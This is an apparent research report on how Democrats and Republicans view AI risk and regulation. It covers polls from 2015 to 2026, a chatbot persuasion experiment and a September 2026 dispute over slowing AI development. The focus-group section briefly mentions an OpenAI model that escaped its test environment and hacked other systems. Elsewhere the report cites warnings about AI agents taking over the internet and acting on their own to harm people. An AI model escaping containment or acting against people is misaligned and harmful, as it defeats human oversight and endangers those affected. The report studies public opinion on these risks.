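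They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

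- a blank screen
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party
- the same partisan warning, with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT

The last group saw facts about Altman that were true but selective. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and they saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photo of him with Trump.

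Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group that saw a blank screen, and by 0.86 in the group that got the strongest warning. The warning removed 28% of the chatbot's effect, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 40%. In the blank-screen group, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest warning. The milder partisan warning reduced the chatbot's effect almost as much, but the general warning made no detectable difference. People seem to have minded the possibility that ChatGPT might favor the other party much more than the possibility that it might be wrong.

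In the conversation records, participants who got the strongest warning resisted by writing and arguing more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed what they read. Their trust in chatbots in general also fell slightly, by about 0.10 standard deviations.

The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. Real "woke AI" attacks may still affect the parties differently, because the researchers told each side that the chatbot was against it, whereas Trump says it is against Republicans. If mostly Republicans hear and believe him, only their trust should fall, and a gap would open. There are already signs of this, since among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The researchers also didn't name Trump as the source of the accusation,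 which could make it more persuasive to his supporters and less persuasive to his opponents.

None of this shows that the attacks change how dangerous people think AI is. Someone can distrust ChatGPT on taxes without thinking about extinction. It is also unclear whether distrust would raise or lower support for regulation. A Republican who thinks chatbots are woke might want the government to restrain the companies that make them, or he might blame regulators for the problem and oppose new rules, as Trump did over Colorado's law.

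### Arguments without a speaker

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested voters' reactions to statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, the investor Marc Andreessen, Altman and David Sacks. They removed the speakers' names and put the statements in random order, so the widely cited results measure what voters thought of the words rather than the speakers. The study was for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption.

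The Pope's statement that AI's builders should "cultivate moral discernment" won the most agreement, at 60% of voters, although few people would oppose moral discernment. Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" got 44%, Altman's prediction of faster scientific progress got 38%, and Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies win got 35%. Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got the least agreement, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

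About 44% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with Sacks, and the same was true of Altman. A party cue would move these people most easily. Toscano and Stone could have measured the effect of each name by showing the names to only half the sample, then comparing the two halves separately for Democrats and Republicans.

Surveys that let people weigh both sides of the argument also don't tell them which party makes which argument, though in real politics they would usually know. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports one such survey from the University of Maryland. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored five regulatory proposals then before Congress and a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. This makes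 it less likely that people support regulation only because nobody has told them about its drawbacks.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll that helps separate the effect of a frame from that of a party cue. A majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question said that this could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Trump, Ted Cruz and Sacks have all used the China argument. If the argument alone leaves a majority for regulation, a later shift among Republicans would more likely be due to who was making it. But the poll did not ask a comparison group the question without mentioning China, so the frame may still have lowered support.

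Campaigners have looked for messages that work on both sides. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes July and August 2026 focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. A case for safety guardrails appealed to all of them when it started with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small, and too unlike ordinary life, to show how many voters would respond the same way. The participants also didn't hear Trump or anyone else reply to the messages.

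Legislators may respond to messages differently, because they follow politics for a living. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to send randomly varied emails to about 7,300 state legislators. Emails with a story about AI, such as a man's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, increased engagement by 30% compared with emails giving basic information about the organization. Expert information increased it about as much. Legislators were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competition, whatever their party. But engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which shows interest, not agreement. The sender was also the same in every email.

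### An experiment that would answer the question

Preemption of state AI rules would make a good first test because Trump and most Democrats who have spoken out disagree about it, so researchers wouldn't have to invent their positions. Many voters also have no firm view. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*, a survey of 763 2024 voters, 55% opposed the ten-year moratorium on state rules, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points, so his real position would conflict with what many of his supporters already thought.

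Everyone in the experiment would read the same neutral description of the proposal. Researchers would then randomly assign the Democrats to four groups, and the Republicans likewise. One group would learn nothing about any leader, one would learn that Democratic leaders oppose the proposal, one that Trump supports it, and one would learn both. The sentence about Trump is the own-party cue for Republicans and the opposing-party cue for Democrats, so each party's supporters would cover all four conditions. The results might look like this, in invented numbers:

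| What people learn | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader's position | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Democratic leaders oppose it | 69% | 48% | 21 |
| Trump supports it | 73% | 42% | 31 |
| Both positions | 75% | 40% | 35 |

The comparison that isolates polarization is between the gaps in the first and last rows:

effect of the dispute on the gap = (75 − 40) − (65 − 52) = 22 points

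If the parties were equally large, total opposition would fall only from 58.5% to 57.5%. The middle rows show where the 22 points come from. In this example, Trump's position lowers opposition among Republicans by 10 points and raises it among Democrats by 8, so nearly half of his effect on the gap comes from people who dislike him.

Measuring a change in the gap takes a large sample. If each of the four percentages comes from n people and is near 50%, the standard error of the change is about 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change with the usual 5% test, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors:

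n = (2.8 / change in the gap)²

| Change in the gap | People per party in each group | Total Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,136 | 25,088 |
| 10 points | 784 | 6,272 |
| 20 points | 196 | 1,568 |

A study designed to detect a 10-point change would thus need about 7,000 people, allowing for some who lean toward neither party. Many experiments are much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), a registered plan to test whether thinking about one's economic or cultural identity changes views on AI, calls for 600 to 800 people in three groups. With 600, it could reliably detect a difference in effects between two kinds of people only if that difference were at least 0.56 standard deviations, or 28 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Verasight's test, with about 400 Republicans and perhaps as many Democrats in each group, could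 reliably detect a change of about 14 points in the partisan gap, which is more than the 11-point widening suggested by its figures.

Researchers could use fewer participants by asking people's views some weeks before the experiment and measuring how far each person moves. They should also ask separately about the policy, general concern and the chance of a catastrophe, since a party cue might change only one of these views. A second round of questions a month or two later would show whether the effects last.

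The comparison group would be the hardest part to get right. Some Republicans who read nothing about Trump in the survey would already know his position and may have shifted toward it before the experiment began. The measured effect would then be too small, and more so as the dispute gets more coverage. One remedy is to ask participants at the end which leaders hold which position and count how many in each group knew. Another is to run the experiment on a question where the parties haven't yet taken sides, though researchers would then have to invent the leaders' positions and tell participants so afterwards.

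## Polls on AI by party since 2015

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on how the parties see AI comes from polls that repeat a question or ask a closely matched one. In polls up to August 2026, Republicans were at first more worried than Democrats, the two parties were equally worried in 2025, and Democrats were more worried on most questions in 2026.

### The early baselines

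In April 2015, 30% of Americans had not heard the term "artificial intelligence". *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (Monmouth University Poll, 2015) reported that 44% of 1,005 adults were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the question in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, the figure was 55%. That 11-point rise is larger than the 6 or 7 points that sampling error could explain.

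Other opinions hardly changed. In 2015, 42% thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 41% thought so in 2023. Another firm asked the same question in 1987 and got 39%. Many Americans were pessimistic about AI long before politicians argued over it, and the share who feared for human survival grew before either party had taken a position on the subject.

These polls are now dated. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI. Worry varied with education, with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school worried, compared with 28% of college graduates.

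### How the parties traded places on general concern

The longest series by party comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By the summer of 2023, the figures were 59% and 46%, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*. In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

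Concern about AI at first rose almost equally in both parties, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all of the increase came after ChatGPT's release. National concern was still at 38% in December 2022 and reached 52% the following summer. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when people hear similar news about a subject and neither party tells its supporters to resist it.

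After 2023, Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 13 points to 1. This change is about three times the margin of error for two surveys of this size. The parties became less polarized, but national concern changed little, falling from 52% to 50%.

A change in question wording probably explains little of this. Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognizing speech, and later surveys dropped that description. The national figure was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new wording a year later.

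Why Republicans started out more concerned is less clear. In the 2021 survey, they also viewed the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information more negatively than Democrats did, so some may have connected AI with technology companies that they suspected of censoring conservatives. Education explains very little of the gap. In 2021, people without a bachelor's degree were 8 points more likely to be concerned than people with one, so even if Democrats were 15 points more likely to have a degree, that would produce a party gap of about 1 point (0.15 × 8).

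Age may have contributed to the later convergence. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that between 2023 and 2025, concern rose from 42% to 47% among adults under 30 and fell from 61% to 56% among those 65 and over. Younger people lean Democratic and older people lean Republican, but both parties have supporters of every age, so these shifts would account for only a small part of the convergence.

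### Did Democrats move ahead?

In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 2 points more than a year earlier. Answers to other questions suggest that Democrats were by then more worried than Republicans.

A Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Adding those who were somewhat concerned brings the figures to 89% and 78%, a gap of 11 points. The parties differed more in how strongly they felt than in whether they were concerned at all. In May, YouGov found that 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society.

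Questions about AI's overall impact produced smaller party gaps. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact on the United States over the next 10 years.

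None of these polls repeated the question on which the parties had been level, so they can't prove that a gap opened afterwards. A Fox News poll comes closer to showing a trend. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The increase was 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so the change among Republicans must have been less than 7 points.

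Party still matters much less to these views than experience with AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That 25-point difference is five times the partisan gap. Differences in use don't explain the partisan gap either, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots.

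### Fears of catastrophe

Polls about catastrophe show a similar reversal, though the wording differs each time. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden's voters, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. The gap was smaller in the YouGov poll that WIOD reported that August, with Republicans ahead 78% to 75%. By April 2025 Democrats were ahead, with 60% of them believing AI would threaten the future of humanity, compared with 53% of Republicans, in a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll reported by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

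The apparent fall in fear between 2023 and 2025 could come from a difference in wording. The August 2023 question was whether AI could someday be a threat, while the Massachusetts question was whether it will be, and more people will agree that a disaster is possible than that it is coming. The gap between the parties is a little easier to compare than the overall level of fear, because both parties answered the same question each time. But the gaps are small and could be partly due to wording or chance. The evidence for a real change is that these polls agree with the concern series and with YouGov's finding that worry about human extinction rose by 19 points among liberals while hardly changing among conservatives.

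The most recent poll with results by party is from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards (*AI Toplines*, 2026). In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of increasingly powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. It found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed.

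The group's question overstates how many people expect a loss of control. It combines two claims, so someone who only thinks Congress should look into the matter may well say yes. It also followed questions that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which would have been fresh in people's minds. And when nearly everyone agrees with a statement, the parties can't differ much on it. The result is evidence that few Republicans reject concern about losing control, but it is weaker evidence that the parties are equally afraid of it.

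### Jobs and other harms

More people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than did a few years ago. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

By 2026, Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs, by 16 to 18 points on three poll questions. Quinnipiac found that 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected a negative effect on employment. Earlier in the year, the center had found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI. In YouGov's May poll, 48%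 of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought it very unlikely that AI would create economic gains for everyone.

The size of the gap depends on the harm. Annenberg asked about six areas in the summer of 2026, and these are the shares expecting a negative impact:

- the environment: 58% of Democrats, 37% of Republicans (+21)
- jobs: 66% and 50% (+16)
- education: 46% and 33% (+13)
- the accuracy of online news: 57% and 45% (+12)
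- privacy: 74% and 65% (+9)
- children's online safety: 66% and 57% (+9)

Americans were divided by party over the environment long before AI, and many people probably answered partly from what they already thought about the environment. Leaders of both parties want action on child safety. The pattern fits Jacobson and colleagues' argument that an AI bill becomes more partisan when legislators attach it to a policy area where the parties already disagree.

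### Regulation

Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to support AI regulation in nearly every poll, but the gap has ranged from 5 to 34 points, depending largely on what the pollster proposed.

The widest partisan gap comes from one of the oldest polls. In January 2023, 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans told Monmouth they favored a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A few months later, Gizmodo reported a Fox News poll in which 82% of Biden voters and 70% of Trump voters thought the federal government should regulate AI, a gap of only 12 points. So many Republicans are unlikely to have changed their minds in that time. Monmouth asked about a new federal agency, which many Republicans dislike whatever it regulates. Its sample was also small, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points on the 34-point gap, so the true gap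 could have been about 20 points.

The Massachusetts poll of April 2025 also found a 12-point gap, with 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in favor of strict regulation. Eichen and colleagues conclude that the parties are "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference once they accounted for ideology, income, age and other characteristics. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so accounting for ideology removes much of what divides the parties. The analysis suggests that party loyalty itself adds little to the disagreement, but a politician looking for votes would still face a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

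Both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys found larger partisan gaps on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, 24 points in the winter and 22 in the summer. Republicans who didn't say "too little" mostly said "about the right amount", which 38% chose in the winter and 31% in the summer. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought in the summer that the government had done too much. The disagreement was between people who wanted more regulation and people content with the current amount, a much milder conflict than one over whether to regulate or deregulate.

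In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Part of this 29-point gap comes from uncertainty, since 18% of Republicans had no opinion, compared with 6% of Democrats. Among those with an opinion, the figures are 94% and 72%, a gap of 22 points. A clear position from Trump could move the undecided Republicans in either direction.

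After a year of argument in Washington over preemption, Republican voters had also not united behind either Trump or their governors on who should write the rules. In the winter, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The states were the choice of 15% of each party, while 47% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats chose the federal government. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be unsure.

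Support for a policy also depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between no regulation of AI developers and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans did. An advocate could truthfully publish either result, and each would give a different impression of the ban's popularity and the gap between the parties.

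### The pace of development

Democrats and Republicans were closer on the speed of AI development than on regulation. YouGov found in May 2026 that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI development was moving too fast. The figures were slightly lower in its poll around June 1, but some people in that poll didn't choose any of the three speeds, while everyone in the May poll chose one, so the drop doesn't show that opinion was softening.

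The same difference explains why Gottfried and colleagues found only 63% of Americans saying "too quickly" in February, when 16% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the figure to 75%, slightly above the 71% that YouGov found in May.

Even when a December 2025 Fox News poll presented rapid AI development as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but most of them also preferred careful development.

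### Trust in government and companies

In March 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, and Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union. Most Democrats (73%) and Republicans (81%) distrusted China.

Trust in companies is more revealing because voters don't elect them. Pew Research Center found that a partisan gap had opened there too, and that by February 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful of companies than Republicans were.

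Republicans and Democrats also grew further apart in their views of some companies. The annual Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also scored higher among Republicans, and their gaps had grown. Anthropic, which the poll first included in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point.

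These are differences in a reputation score, so they aren't comparable to differences in percentages. They also don't support the newspaper's statement that Democrats now have almost no favorable view of AI companies. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and only 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said yes. Democrats were more likely to say no, 54% to 35%, while most Republicans said they didn't know enough to judge.

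### The record in one table

The table lists the main poll results by type of attitude, from general concern to trust. A positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer. Only rows with the same pollster and question wording can be compared over time.

| Date | Pollster or report | Wording (shortened) | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 31% | 45% | −14 |
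| Summer 2023 | Pew, in Mahoning Matters | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Jun 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Mar 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | +21 |
| May 2026 | YouGov | Pessimistic about long-term effects | 59% | 46% | +13 |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Hill | AI could threaten humanity | 60%* | 70%* | −10 |
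| Aug 2023 | YouGov, in WIOD | AI could threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| Apr 2025 | Eichen and colleagues | AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| Jun 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Serious risk of losing control; Congress should act | 87% | 82% | +5 |
| Mar 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Fewer job opportunities | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| Jun–Jul 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on jobs | 66% | 50% | +16 |
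| Jan 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | Favor a federal AI agency | 70% | 36% | +34 |
| Spring 2023 | Fox News, in Gizmodo | Federal government should regulate AI | 82%* | 70%* | +12 |
| Apr 2025 | Eichen and colleagues | Strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Mar 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Government is not doing enough | 88% | 59% | +29 |
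| Jun–Jul 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| May 2026 | YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| About Jun 1, 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Mar 2025 | Pew Research Center | Trust the US to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| 2024 | Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in government on AI | 54% | 70% | −16 |
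| Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in government on AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| 2024 | Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in companies on AI | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in companies on AI | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The asterisks mark polls that compared Biden voters with Trump voters instead of Democrats with Republicans.

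### Differences in samples and sponsors

Pew and Annenberg interview people from panels recruited by random sampling. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, Monmouth combined random dialing with lists, and Fox News draws its sample from a national voter file. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use online panels, which people can usually join by signing up. Random selection is safer but doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because most people decline. The response rate for Pew's February 2026 survey was 3%, counting everyone who refused to join the panel or dropped out of it. Weighting can correct for known differences, such as age and past vote, but may miss others.

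Pollsters also differ on who counts as a Democrat or a Republican. Pew and Annenberg include independents who lean toward a party. Monmouth, Quinnipiac, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute report independents separately, so the people they count as Democrats and Republicans are more committed to their party, and the gap between the parties will often be wider.

The way a poll groups respondents by party can change the partisan gap it reports. The Annenberg Public Policy Center first reported that 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans in its winter survey expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. In August it republished the same survey with respondents grouped differently by party, and the figures became 45% and 38%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 7, while the gap on regulation stayed at 24.

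A sponsor with a stake can also influence a result without altering any numbers, by choosing the questions and which answers to publicize. The AI Policy Institute gave arguments for and against several of its policies, which makes those questions fairer than the one about losing control. Its main finding, that majorities of both parties want more regulation, matches those of neutral pollsters. For the exact level of support, Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's simpler questions are more reliable. WIOD's report doesn't identify who paid for the August 2023 YouGov poll, so that sponsor may also have had a stake.

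### Do the gaps follow the presidency?

On every poll question asked both before and after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, Democrats became warier of AI relative to Republicans. This is the shift we would expect if people judge AI partly by who is president.

The signed gap moved most, by 29 points, on confidence in the government to regulate AI. The presidency is the obvious cause, though it may explain only part of this shift, because the gap also moved by 14 points on concern about AI in daily life and by 13 on confidence in companies, and neither question mentions the government. Whatever caused those smaller shifts probably contributed to the larger one. If so, naming the government accounts for about half of the 29 points.

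The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll put several similar proposals to the same people, which allows a further check. In one question, respondents read that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test advanced models before release. 65% of Republicans supported this testing, compared with 56% of Democrats. Another question offered a choice between voluntary and required safety review, without describing anything the government was doing. On that question, 70% of Democrats chose required review, compared with 62% of Republicans.

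The gap moved from −9 to +8 within a single questionnaire. The margin of error on each gap is about 10 points, so either gap alone could be due to chance, but the 17-point difference between them is less likely to be. Some Democrats who wanted mandatory review seem to have been reluctant to endorse testing by Trump's government. But the first question also gave arguments against testing, including the danger of too much government influence over private companies.

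Public views of AI companies may also depend on the companies' relationships with the president. His administration has promoted AI and cut back regulation, and Republicans have come to think better of OpenAI than Democrats do. Anthropic is the exception. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That could have reduced its support among Republicans and increased it among Democrats, canceling the Republican advantage that other AI companies have. But there is no earlier score for Anthropic to compare with, and many people may know little about the company. Only 6% of Americans used its chatbot, Claude, in February 2026, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

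Which party holds the presidency does not explain the gap on regulation so easily. Democrats were more favorable to regulation than Republicans under Biden in 2023 and again under Trump in 2025 and 2026. A Republican could have opposed new federal powers when Biden would be the one using them, then decided under Trump that the government was already doing enough, without ever wanting more regulation. A simpler explanation is that the parties brought their older disagreement about regulating business to a new industry, and that the presidency widens or narrows the gap depending on how the pollster asks the question.

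All of this evidence covers a single change of president. In the same years, millions of people started using chatbots, fear for jobs grew, and company leaders such as Sam Altman gave money to Trump's inaugural fund. Any of these could have affected Democrats and Republicans differently. A Democratic president would provide a much better test. If the president's party caused the shift, Republicans should become the more worried party again.

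## The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI down

Until September 2026, a Republican had to follow the news closely to know what Trump thought about the dangers of AI. That changed within a few days, when the heads of the largest AI companies asked for slower development and he publicly refused. Several pollsters interviewed people over the next two weeks, so the dispute is the best real-world test so far of whether a president's position on AI risk divides the public.

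### Five days in September

Pressure for a slowdown had been building inside the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that in July, 1,134 people who worked at AI labs signed a letter urging the government to develop ways to control how fast AI advances. Trump took a side before the appeal that made the dispute famous. On Thursday, September 10, he dismissed fears of human extinction and pointed to the American lead over China.

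That appeal came on Saturday, September 12, in an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. He also wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China, because one company acting alone would not be enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said the same day that they agreed with his concerns. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters.

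Trump responded on Sunday that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails", but his main point was that the United States led China and "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he called the warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down if they thought they should, but to stop pretending that they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic.

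House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, supported Trump. He told CNN on Sunday that a rush to regulate would lose the race to China, and that he wanted the companies to lead in making AI safer. Democrats had no equally simple position. Bernie Sanders had asked for a pause in August, but other Democrats were still debating how much to regulate, and Richard Blumenthal was pushing for a vote on a bill he had written with the Republican Josh Hawley. Garekar describes congressional leaders as agreeing that something should be done but lacking firm plans.

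Republicans could therefore take a clear cue from their own president and Speaker, while the most vocal people on the other side were company heads, who don't lead the Democratic Party or any other.

### What the theory predicts

If voters follow party leaders, Republicans should have moved toward Trump's view after September 13. Democrats should have moved away from it, even without a strong cue from their own leaders, because people can turn against a view when a politician they dislike endorses it. In both parties, the people who pay the most attention to politics should have moved the most.

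Opinion should also have moved more on some questions than on others. Trump said that AI's dangers were exaggerated and that slowing down would help China, so the gap between the parties should have grown on how serious the risks are, how fast development should go and how much China matters. He never said that people should lose control of AI, so Republicans could agree with everything he said and still want AI kept under human control.

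### The polls that followed

The AI Policy Institute's survey, *Trump and AI*, began two days after Trump's remarks in Ireland. The table shows the main party results from September.

| Interview dates | Source | Answer | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 15–16 | *Trump and AI* | Prioritize safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| Sep 15–16 | *Trump and AI* | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | −36 |
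| Sep 15–16 | *Trump and AI* | Think Trump prioritizes innovation over safety | 63% | 42% | +21 |
| Sep 18–21 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Sep 24–28 | Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

Many of the 73% of Republicans who put safety ahead of innovation did not know they were disagreeing with Trump, so the figure is not clearly a rejection of him. When asked which of the two Trump prioritized, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Republicans who want safety first and believe Trump does too don't have to choose between their view and his. Democrats had a clearer picture of his position, with 63% saying innovation and only 3% safety.

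These answers give a rough idea of how many Republicans had received the cue, and so of how large a shift to expect. In Barber and Pope's 2018 experiment, among Republicans who cared very much about an issue, hearing that Trump took the conservative side had an effect equivalent to about 9 in every 100 switching to his position. If only the 42% who saw him as favoring innovation responded that strongly, the shift among all Republicans would be

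0.42 × 9 = 3.8 points

Republicans who thought Trump favored safety might even have moved the other way. A change of about 4 points is too small for an ordinary pair of polls to detect, since the margin of error on a change in the Republican figure is between 6 and 7 points for a survey like AP-NORC's. The calculation is crude, because someone can know that Trump opposed a slowdown without describing him as putting innovation first, and people may have been slow to hear the news. But it means that a small change in the polls would not show that Trump has little influence.

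The larger gap in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) looks more like what the theory predicts. Independents fell between the parties, with 45% calling the risks very serious. But Quinnipiac had already found a similar party gap in March, before the dispute, of 21 points in the share who were very concerned about AI. The two polls worded their questions differently, so comparing them can't rule out a change.

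Politico's poll, published on September 16, presented the China argument directly to respondents. Its interviews took place before Trump's refusal or within three days of it. According to Goddard's summary, respondents recognized serious risks from the most advanced models, but many, particularly Trump voters, also wanted to keep the American lead. That view fits Trump's argument, though his voters may already have held it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days later, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted development slowed but not stopped, which is close to what Amodei had asked for.

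AP-NORC's poll has the most detail on where the parties agreed. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave that answer on both goals and on promoting innovation. Republicans rated competing with other countries higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated limiting environmental harm higher.

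The agreement on human control is good news for anyone who wants both parties to support safety rules, but it is little evidence about Trump's influence, because he had not told Republicans to oppose human control. The answers on innovation are better evidence, because he had spent two weeks arguing that the country must win a technological race. Republicans were still no more likely than Democrats to call innovation a high priority. If Trump influenced Republicans at all, it was on the rivalry with China.

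### Approval of Trump's handling of AI

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, 18% disapproved and the rest were not sure. In national polls in September, approval rose from 19% to 31% in less than two weeks, mostly because pollsters differed in how they treated people without an opinion. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the dispute was helping him.

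| Source | Approve | Disapprove | Neither answer | Approve, excluding "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, Sep 15–16 | 19% | 52% | 29% | 27% |
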